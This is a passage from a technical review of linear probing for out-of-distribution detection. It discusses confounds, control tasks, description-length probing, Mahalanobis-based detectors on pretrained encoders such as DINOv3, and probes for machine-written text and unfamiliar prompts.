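| NINCO | 89.9 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 66.5 |

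The paper describes the scores as stable, which is accurate for iNaturalist but not for NINCO or ImageNet-V2. On NINCO, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 10.1% to 6.4%. On ImageNet-V2, the score rose from 60.5% to 66.5%, where chance is 50%, and it was still rising at the largest size. The separability of ImageNet-V2 is therefore probably higher than 66.5%, but these numbers don't show how much higher.

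Part of the rise may come from longer training. Every probe trained for ten passes through its data, so a probe with five times as many images also got about five times as many weight updates. Training each probe until its validation loss stops falling would remove this difference. If a plot of AUROC against the number of examples is then still climbing, the result underestimates what a linear probe could do. Comparisons between OOD datasets should also use equal numbers of images, because otherwise the smaller dataset can look harder than it is.

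Some benchmarks are too small for this kind of probe. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* contains 655 OOD images from 522 classes, so most classes have only one image. Training on half of the images leaves about 330 for testing, so a measured error of 20% would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

### Compression, resolution and collection method

ID and OOD images usually come from different collections, so they may differ in camera, resolution, compression or photographic style as well as in class. The probe can separate them using any of these differences that the features preserve.

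The effect is strong on ImageNet-C. Its corrupted images belong to ImageNet's own classes, yet Long and colleagues' probe had a higher AUROC on it (98.7%) than on SSB-hard or NINCO, whose classes are new. A researcher who knew only that number might conclude that the network represents unfamiliar classes extremely well.

Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet made the features sensitive to factors other than class. Alternatively, the network may never have discarded information about those factors. In either case, high separability does not show which difference the probe detected.

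ImageNet-V2 gives a rough idea of how well a probe can separate two datasets just because they were collected separately. Its makers tried to repeat ImageNet's original procedure with the same classes, and the probe still distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 66.5%. Datasets collected by quite different procedures may differ more. For example, over half of NINCO's classes come from a dataset of wildlife photographs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* raises the same concern about NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, because their images come from outside ImageNet's pipeline and may have a covariate shift that detectors can use.

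*Fi-ImageNet-1k* addressed this problem by finding OOD images inside ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had flagged 2,597 images that it could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They identified 655 images as OOD, found a valid ImageNet class for 962 and could not settle the remaining 980.

The new set was much harder than NINCO: for one strong network, the lowest FPR95 among 21 post-hoc detectors was 3.8 times as high. This increase does not measure how much the detectors had relied on collection cues, because the new images also resemble ImageNet classes so closely that ImageNet's original annotators mistook them for members of those classes. Isolating the collection effect would require OOD images of equal difficulty from both inside and outside the ID collection.

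Long and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds uses this design on a larger scale, with familiar and new breeds from the same collection. When the ID and OOD images can't come from one collection, the experimenter can at least resize and compress them all in the same way. The experimenter can then train a second probe on only simple measurements, such as average color, sharpness and file size, to see how well these predict the ID and OOD labels without the network.

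### Familiar images and memorized images

A network's features for a photograph it trained on can differ from its features for a new photograph of the same class, because training directly adjusts the network to classify the first photograph correctly. If the ID examples come from the training set, the probe may separate them from the OOD examples by detecting which images the network trained on, since none of the OOD images were in that set.

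Long and colleagues describe their ID examples only as random ImageNet images, without saying whether they came from the training or validation set. If they were training images, the probe could be separating them from ImageNet-V2 partly because the network was trained on them, rather than because the two datasets differ. A second probe, trained to distinguish the network's training images from held-out images of the same classes, can test for this effect. Its error should be close to 50%. If the error is lower, the ID examples for the main experiment need to come from the held-out images.

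### OOD sets that contain familiar objects

Some images in OOD benchmarks show ImageNet objects after all. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets and ignored the unclear cases. The share of images with an ID object was:

| Test set | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
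| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some images labeled OOD contain ID objects. Sometimes a whole OOD class falls under an ID class, as the "hayfield" class in Places falls under "hay" in ImageNet. In other images the ID object is incidental, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image themselves and removed any that contained, or might contain, an ID object.

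Contamination, where out-of-distribution test images contain in-distribution objects, penalizes models that recognize those objects. One photograph shows an empty desert road beside a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognized the pole with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as a mistake, while a weaker ResNet-50 missed it and was credited with rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed contaminated images from four test sets, the transformer's FPR95 fell with both detection methods they tried, in some cases by more than half.

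The effect on a probe is less obvious, because the probe trains on the contaminated labels. If a share $p$ of the OOD images contains ID objects, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}}+p\,A_{\text{contaminated}}.$$

A detector that could not distinguish the contaminated images from ID images would have $A_{\text{contaminated}}=50\%$. On SSB-hard, with $p=0.416$, its overall AUROC could not exceed 79.2%. Long and colleagues' probe reached 96.8%, so its AUROC on the contaminated images must have been at least 92%, even if it separated the clean images from ID images perfectly. The probe therefore distinguishes most of the contaminated images from ImageNet images, although they also contain ImageNet objects.

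The probe may be using a legitimate difference, since a photograph with an unfamiliar animal in front of a familiar object differs from a typical ImageNet photograph. But it may also be using traces of how the dataset was assembled, and the AUROC doesn't show how much each contributes.

Contamination also affects the comparison with post-hoc scores. The gap between the probe and the best score was widest on SSB-hard, where SCALE reached an AUROC of 77.2%. By the same arithmetic, a score with an AUROC of 85.2% on the clean images, as SCALE has on NINCO, and 50% on the contaminated ones would have an overall AUROC of 70.6%. That is below SCALE's actual result, so contamination could account for much of the gap that led Long and colleagues to recommend SSB-hard for further research. Repeating the comparison on a cleaned subset would show how much.

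### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who probe language models have long worried that a probe's success may come more from what the probe learned than from what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to test for this. The paper's probes predicted each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. The control task instead assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task in new sentences only by memorizing each word's label.

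They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most popular way of restraining probes.

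Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage may come from easier access to each word's identity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the answer to the concern that high accuracy reflects the probe's capacity. Control tasks need some adaptation for ID and OOD images. In the obvious version, each image gets its own random label, so no probe can predict the labels of new images, and the held-out error is 50% whatever the probe's capacity. This control can reveal a fault such as duplicate images across the training and test sets, but it cannot measure selectivity.

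A closer equivalent gives each class a random label. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, all of CIFAR-100's leopards might be labelled "OOD" and all of CIFAR-10's cats "ID". The probe trains on some images of each class and is tested on others. Cover's result suggests that it may do very well. If the 110 classes form tight clusters, the probe mainly has to separate 110 cluster centers in a 512-dimensional space, which a flat boundary can do under almost any labelling. The same is true of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and NINCO's 64 in ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions.

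A low linear probing error may mean only that each class occupies its own region of feature space. The error can be low even if OOD inputs share no common direction that marks them as unfamiliar, which is one reason a probe can fail on new kinds of OOD data.

The experimenter can test this more directly using only ID data. For a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, the experimenter labels fifty classes "ID" and the other fifty "OOD". If the probe separates these groups as well as it separates real ID and OOD data, its success on the real data is no evidence that the features encode whether a class is unfamiliar. If the experimenter instead splits images from the same classes into two random halves, the probe's error should be 50%, and a lower error points to a fault in the procedure.

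Comparing the result with that of an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of the separation comes from training. Alain and Bengio's digit experiment showed that random layers can make classes easier to separate. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, cites several language studies with the same finding and concludes that results on trained features need to be compared with this baseline. House numbers and CIFAR photographs look so different that an untrained network might separate them too.

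When Long and colleagues replaced ImageNet's fine classes with broader parent classes, separability fell overall. Compression and resolution had not changed, so this is some indirect evidence that the probe's results on the original network depend at least partly on what the network learned from the class labels.

### Controls for a known confound

A control can also measure how much one suspected cue contributes to a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain.

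One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn how success varies with position but nothing else. Selectivity, the real probe's AUROC minus the control's, was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, so those probes detected more than position. It averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5.

The same design works for image resolution. Suppose the ID and OOD sets are equally large, and 80% of OOD images and 20% of ID images have low resolution. The experimenter shuffles the ID and OOD labels among the low-resolution images, and separately among the others. A control probe that detects resolution perfectly would have an AUROC of 80%. If the real probe reaches 90%, its AUROC is only ten points higher than resolution alone could provide.

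Control tasks can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts parts of speech by prompting the language model. Its accuracy on the control task was 74.5%, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. A model's features encode which word they belong to, which helps with any task that assigns labels by word. Similarly, an image network that clusters its classes tightly will make random labels assigned by class easy to learn, so low selectivity on that control is partly due to the network.

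### Measuring the effort as well as the error

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the features of $n$ images but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first block at full cost, which is one bit per label for "ID" and "OOD". Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has everything. If the blocks end at $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

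$$L=t_1-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $z$ stands for the features, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that predicts well after a few examples gives a short code.

For instance, suppose 800 labels are encoded in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400, and the first block takes 1 bit per label. The last three blocks take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits per label with network A's features, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with network B's. Both probes end up equally good, but the code is 250 bits long for A and 390 for B, because the probe needs more examples to learn the boundary from B's features.

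Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a larger nonlinear probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the code for the random labels was much longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels in eight, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

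Code length also showed the effect of training more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, a probe on ELMo's first contextual layer had an accuracy of 97.8%. When random weights replaced the trained ones above the lowest layer, accuracy fell to 95.7% and the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

For ID and OOD labels, this measure would distinguish datasets that Long and colleagues' probe learned at different speeds, such as iNaturalist and NINCO. But a confound can also produce a short code. A probe can learn to detect heavy compression from very few examples, so a dataset whose ID and OOD images differed in this way would get an excellent score.

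### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the features $R$ and a property $T$, which is how much the features reduce uncertainty about the property. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\ \geq\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

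$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the features, which is one bit when ID and OOD labels are equally common. $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy on new data. In this case, if a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, the features contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. If a neural network has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, they contain at least 0.7. A probe with lower cross-entropy always gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to limit the probe's capacity.

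They also object to selectivity as a criterion. The best way to solve a control task is to memorize a label for every word, so selecting for a low control score favors probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since it is a normal part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. A network cannot add information about its input, and it loses none if it gives every input different features. A perfect probe would then find exactly as much information in the features as in the original sentence or photograph, so its result would depend only on the data. An untrained network that gave every photograph different features would score as well as the best trained one.

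The difference between representations is how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not supply one. Linear probing error is a crude measure of it that fixes the probe in advance. The strongest probe is the right instrument for testing whether the features contain a distinction at all, while the linear error is appropriate for measuring how accessible that distinction is. Reporting both shows how much the result depends on the choice of probe.

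Their alternative to control tasks is to compare the features with a simpler version of them. In only five of eleven languages did features from BERT, a language model, contain more extractable information about parts of speech than a fixed vector for each word. Belinkov notes that later work found this kind of control almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. For OOD data, the corresponding test is to train a strong probe on the network's features and another on simple image measurements, then compare the results.

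### Present does not mean used

A probe can show that a network's features differ between ID and OOD images, but because it is trained separately from the network, it can't show that the network uses this difference to produce its output. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's features. A network can evidently encode a property that is of no use for the task it was trained on.

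A good probing result makes it more plausible that the model uses the probed property, but doesn't establish that it does. Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues (2021), in which the model's predictions tended to follow properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length. Tamkin and colleagues (2020), by contrast, found that the layers with the best probing results were not always the ones that mattered when they trained the model further.

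To test whether the classifier uses the direction found by the probe, an experimenter can remove the part of each feature vector that lies along the probe's weight vector, much as *CORE* does with the weights of the predicted class, and recompute the logits. If the logits hardly change, the classifier barely uses that direction. This could easily happen in ResNet-50, where many feature directions affect no logit. A large change would show that the direction affects the output, but not that it does so because it marks unfamiliar images. If several directions carry the same information, removing one may change the logits little even though the network uses them all.

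Whether this limitation matters depends on the claim. An engineer building a detector on top of the features only needs the ID–OOD difference to be present in them, since the detector will use it even if the classifier doesn't. The same is true of an audit comparing how much of that difference two networks preserve. But the presence of the difference doesn't show that a classifier recognises unfamiliar inputs, or that its confidence takes them into account. Supporting those claims requires an intervention or a test of the classifier's output.

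### A reporting checklist

A published linear probing error is much easier to interpret if the paper states:

- the network, the layer, the number of features, and whether the probe has an intercept
- the number of ID and OOD images in the training and test parts, with a balanced error or an AUROC if the numbers differ
- the held-out error, its spread over repeated runs, and how the experimenter chose the regularisation
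- the error at several training sizes
- which OOD data the probe trained on and which it was tested on
- the source, resolution and compression of both sets, and whether the network had trained on the ID images
- how many OOD images contain familiar objects, from a manual check of a sample
- the same probe's error on an untrained network, on two groups of ID classes, and on familiar classes from a new collection
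- any intervention that supports a claim about what the network uses

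## What do probes show about large pretrained image and language models?

Most of the networks described so far learned their features from the ID data. Engineers now often start from a large pretrained encoder instead, such as DINOv3, which learned image features without labels from a very large collection of web images. Such an encoder may have already trained on data that is OOD for the task. For example, house cats are OOD for a CIFAR-100 task, but DINOv3 has almost certainly trained on photographs of cats. For a pretrained encoder, ID data therefore means the task's data, whatever the encoder trained on earlier.

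Li and colleagues' oracle is direct evidence about linear separation in such features, and it made some errors even on a very large DINOv2 model. Most newer image studies test detectors that use no OOD examples. Their results are related to linear probing error, but a detector can improve a lot while the probing error hardly changes.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Many of these studies use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. For a feature vector $z$, it equals

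$$M(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the ID features around their class means. A label-free version uses a single mean and a single covariance for all the ID data.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A shift of 3 in the first feature adds only 0.09 to the distance, while the same shift in the second adds 9.

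The distance works much better with some encoders than with others. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared 12 transformers, all fine-tuned on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Average FPR95 over five OOD sets ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) did worse on every network, with values from 44.8% to 58.1%. Eleven of the networks belong to four families, in which some members had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet:

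| Family | Without the larger ImageNet | With the larger ImageNet | With the larger ImageNet and a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 45.7% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| DeiT3 | 43.3% | 37.6% | 36.6% |
| CLIP | 40.2% | 33.5% | 29.7% |
| EVA02 | 37.6% | 40.8% | not tested |

In all three families that included a larger network, its FPR95 was 1.0 to 10.4 percentage points lower than the smaller network's. The additional training data helped three families and hurt the fourth.

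Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that predict these differences. The best predictor was the product of the number of directions in which neighbouring images vary and the rate at which the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. A lower product went with better detection. They also rescaled the feature vectors, replacing $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, and used the product to choose $\beta$ from ID data alone. This lowered the average FPR95 from 37.2% to 35.3%. Rescaling every vector to length one ($\beta=1$) gave 36.0%.

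For one ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, the directions with the least variance accounted for most of the separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Keeping only the leading principal components would discard those directions.

### Does a larger image encoder help?

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, applied the label-free Mahalanobis distance to three sizes of DINOv3 without training the encoders any further. The AUROCs include these:

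| ID data | OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Near-OOD detection improved substantially with size, while detection of house numbers became slightly worse. For the small-image datasets, Barkley and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging it for the encoder, so differences in original resolution are unlikely to explain the results.

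They also tested a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the ID features and uses it to measure how typical a new feature vector is. On the two ImageNet-200 tasks, the average AUROCs of the two detectors differed by 9.3 points with the small encoder but only 0.5 points with the large one. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% on the large encoder. Fort and colleagues had reached 96.2% without using outliers, but they had to fine-tune a transformer on CIFAR-100 to do so.

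These gains don't show that linear probing error fell. Suppose an encoder has 1,024 independent features with variance 1, and the OOD mean lies five standard deviations from the ID mean. The best linear probe mislabels 0.6% of the images, but the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 65%. If the shift doubles to ten standard deviations, the AUROC rises to about 93%, while the probe's error can fall by at most 0.6 points. Matched probes on all three encoders would be needed to tell whether the larger ones separate the data better or only make the shift easier to detect with the Mahalanobis distance.

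### A class probe on DINOv3

Class probes on pretrained features can also serve as OOD detectors. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, trained three kinds of class probe on the same frozen features from DINOv3-Huge and scored all of them with MSP. The average FPR95 over ten runs was:

| Class probe | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers |
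|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with calibrated confidence | 3.2% | 3.7% | 27.6% |
| Earlier Bayesian method (VBLL) | 2.6% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| New Bayesian method (IBProbit) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 17.9% |

Each column uses the same features and images, so its linear probing error is constant. The differences within a column come entirely from the class probes, so the experiment tests a detector, not how well DINOv3 separates ID from OOD data.

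The new method keeps track of its uncertainty about the probe's weights. Before computing the probabilities, it divides all the class scores for a feature vector $x$ by

$$s(x)=\sqrt{1+q\lVert x\rVert^2+x^\top\Sigma_w x},$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes the uncertainty about the weights and $q$ is a small constant. The ID data leaves the weights most uncertain in directions where its features vary little. An input with a large component in such a direction gets a larger $s(x)$ and therefore a lower top-class probability. The last term acts much like a Mahalanobis distance, although the final score is still MSP.

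House numbers were much harder to detect as OOD when CIFAR-100 was the ID data than when CIFAR-10 was. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, they were even harder to detect than CIFAR-100 images were for a CIFAR-10 probe, although house numbers are far OOD data. A probe with 100 classes can split its probability among more classes on an ID image, so MSP results from different ID datasets are weak evidence of which OOD data the encoder separates best.

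### When all the training images look alike

Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder can remove some of the distinctions it started with. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using eight datasets that each cover a single domain, such as tissue samples, satellite images or food. They withheld about a third of the classes in each dataset and tested two kinds of OOD data: images from the withheld classes and images from other domains. The table gives the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance, with OOD images as the positive class.

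| Network | Other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with DINOv2 as a teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |

The frozen encoder was excellent at telling a tissue sample from a photograph of scenery, but poor at recognising a new type of tissue. Fine-tuning made it better at recognising new tissue types but much worse at telling tissue from scenery. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to the training objective. If every training image is a tissue sample, the features that distinguish tissue from scenery do not help classify the images, so training tends to shrink those features.

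They measured this with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$, it equals

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

Variance spread evenly over six directions gives an effective rank of 6. The ResNet-50 trained on satellite images has 2,048 features but had an effective rank of only 8.1. The teacher method also trains the network to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the class means, which raised the effective rank on satellite images to 15.9.

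A representation with low effective rank can still have a low linear probing error, because a probe can offset a feature's small variance with a large weight. On the six datasets with the most severe collapse, in 28 of 30 train-test splits, OOD images had more of their feature vector outside the main class directions than ID images did. Yang and colleagues therefore do not claim that every score must fail, but they did not train ID-versus-OOD probes to measure how much of the difference remained.

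Marković and colleagues found a related decline when they fine-tuned all of DINOv3-Huge on ImageNet. As training continued, MSP became worse at detecting the covariate shift in ImageNet-R. Its AUROC ended 2.8 to 7.3 points below its peak, depending on the output layer, while accuracy on ImageNet-R held steady or improved. They attribute the decline to the network becoming more confident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R.

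### Choosing a score from the shape of the features

The best OOD detection score depends on the features, so it may be possible to choose a score by measuring the features. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, using four small-image datasets as ID data. They grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate pretrained model.

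On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the OOD data got farther away. On the transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly the main ID directions could reconstruct an image's features. The ImageNet results in *One Model, Many Behaviors* support a similar conclusion, that many detectors may have been unintentionally tuned to the features of convolutional networks.

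Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then measured neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point while the class means spread out evenly. From eight such measurements on the ID training data, they predicted a shortlist of good scores for a new network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18, both convolutional networks. Compared with the strongest fixed choice, the best score on the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%. This result assumes that the engineer can find the best score on the shortlist. It may not hold for a frozen encoder such as DINOv3, because the test covered only a transfer between two convolutional networks.

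### Telling machine-written text from human text

The evidence about trained linear probes is better for language models. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish machine-written text from human-written text. They passed each text through a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and took the features of the last token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. They reduced each layer's features from 4,096 dimensions to 100 principal components, trained a logistic regression on each layer, and averaged the scores across layers.

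In this study, "OOD" instead stands for "out-of-domain" and refers to text from a setting missing from the probe's training data, such as a new language. The probe still has to tell human-written text from machine-written text, but it does not have to detect that the language is new.

There were four benchmarks with four settings each, and 1,500 training texts per setting. Averaging the published AUROCs within each benchmark gives:

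| What changes in the new setting | Probe, same setting | Probe, new setting | Best of four other trained detectors, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text (such as Reddit or news) | 100.0% | 97.4% | 87.3% |
| Language | 93.9% | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| Model that wrote the text | 98.8% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
| Writing task | 94.7% | 89.2% | 78.8% |

The probes lost between 1.8 and 5.5 points in a new setting but still outperformed the other detectors. On the hardest task, in which a machine continues a paragraph that a person began, the AUROC fell from 94.2% to 80.9%.

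The weight vectors of probes trained on different settings pointed in similar directions, which would explain the transfer. The similarity was high within a benchmark but only moderate between benchmarks, and Quaremba and colleagues tested transfer only within benchmarks. They say their results do not establish a universal direction for machine-written text. Successful transfer makes it unlikely that the probes relied mainly on quirks of one setting, but it does not rule out a surface cue that all the settings share, such as a typical pattern of punctuation.

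In the settings Quaremba and colleagues examined, 10 to 100 training texts were also enough to learn the direction with nearly the best performance. Neural-network probes did worse as they became more complex. The researchers take this as evidence that the boundary is linear, but with so few training texts, overfitting could produce the same pattern. Text length mattered more. For abstracts from a research archive, the AUROC was 85.0% with 25 characters of text and 99.3% with 200.

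### Does the probe respond to content or to format?

Probes on a language model's hidden states, its internal features for a prompt, can detect differences in format instead of content. For example, Yeh and Li's probes for retrieved documents have near-perfect accuracy, but prompts with and without a document differ in length and layout, so this accuracy alone doesn't show that the features represent what the document contains.

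Comparisons between prompts that all contain documents are more informative. In one, every prompt had a relevant document, and half also had three distracting ones. On trivia questions, the probes' accuracy was only 60% to 70% across three language models. These prompts differed greatly in length, so length alone did not make them easy to separate. On yes-or-no questions, however, accuracy was 98% for Gemma 3, 93% for Llama 4 and 51% for Qwen3. In another comparison, probes on an early layer distinguished relevant from random documents with only 49% to 64% accuracy on trivia questions. The low accuracies are hard to interpret, because the reduction to 16 principal components may have discarded the information that distinguishes the prompts.

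Yeh and Li also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In plots of the hidden states, random documents moved the tuned models' features far from those for the question alone, but this shift was largely absent in the untuned models. The tuned Gemma 3 declined to answer 97.6% of the easy trivia questions when given a random document, compared with 3.8% for the untuned version. A difference in document length cannot explain this contrast between models. The shift may reflect the model preparing to decline more than the document being unfamiliar.

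### Flagging unfamiliar prompts

Barkley and colleagues tested whether hidden states can reveal that a prompt itself is unfamiliar. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt and computed the label-free Mahalanobis distance. In CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, the OOD requests have purposes that the ID data does not cover. In the second test, the ID data is SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and the OOD text comes from other collections. The AUROCs were:

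| Encoder | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 95.1% |

Detection on CLINC150 improved with each larger Qwen3 model, but the older and much smaller BERT remained the best on SST. Text from different collections can differ in style and sentence length as well as subject, so a high AUROC on SST may partly reflect those differences. CLINC150 is closer to a test of meaning, because its familiar and unfamiliar inputs are all requests to an assistant.

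A system could run this check before it starts replying, since it has to compute the prompt's hidden states anyway. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds. Barkley and colleagues illustrated this with one familiar and one unfamiliar request. They set the threshold so that 99% of familiar requests would pass. The score was unstable over the first few words and became more reliable as the request went on.

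These detectors are trained only on familiar prompts. An engineer could instead train an ID-versus-OOD probe on examples of unfamiliar prompts as well, but would then need to test it on other kinds of unfamiliar prompts, since a probe trained to flag questions about medicine might miss unfamiliar questions about law.

### Why a direction transfers in text but often not in images

The probes for machine-written text transferred to new settings much better than Du and colleagues' image probes did to new OOD data when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. For a new writing task, AUROC fell from 94.7% to 89.2%. Under the Gaussian model used earlier for mismatched probes, this corresponds roughly to a 40° angle between the learned direction and the best one. For Du and colleagues' labelled CIFAR-100 network, tested on CIFAR-10, the angle is about 68°.

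The likely reason is that the labels mean different things. Machine-written texts share an origin, and language models may leave similar traces in an encyclopedia entry and a Reddit post. Images of house numbers and cats have nothing in common except that both are missing from CIFAR-100, so a single direction need not separate both from the ID data. Du and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that an image probe can still transfer well when its training outliers resemble the test data. The difference therefore depends more on the kind of label than on whether the data are images or text, and a probe for unfamiliar prompts could have the same difficulty as a probe for unfamiliar images.

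The text probes also give more direct evidence about model size. When the probes were tested in the same setting as their training data, average AUROC across the four writing tasks rose from 92.8% with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 96.2% with 4 billion parameters and 97.4% with 32 billion. Within the Llama family, it rose only from 93.4% with 1 billion to 94.7% with 8 billion. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so size was not the only factor. Every probe used 100 components per layer, so wider layers alone do not explain the larger models' higher scores, but having more layers to average might.
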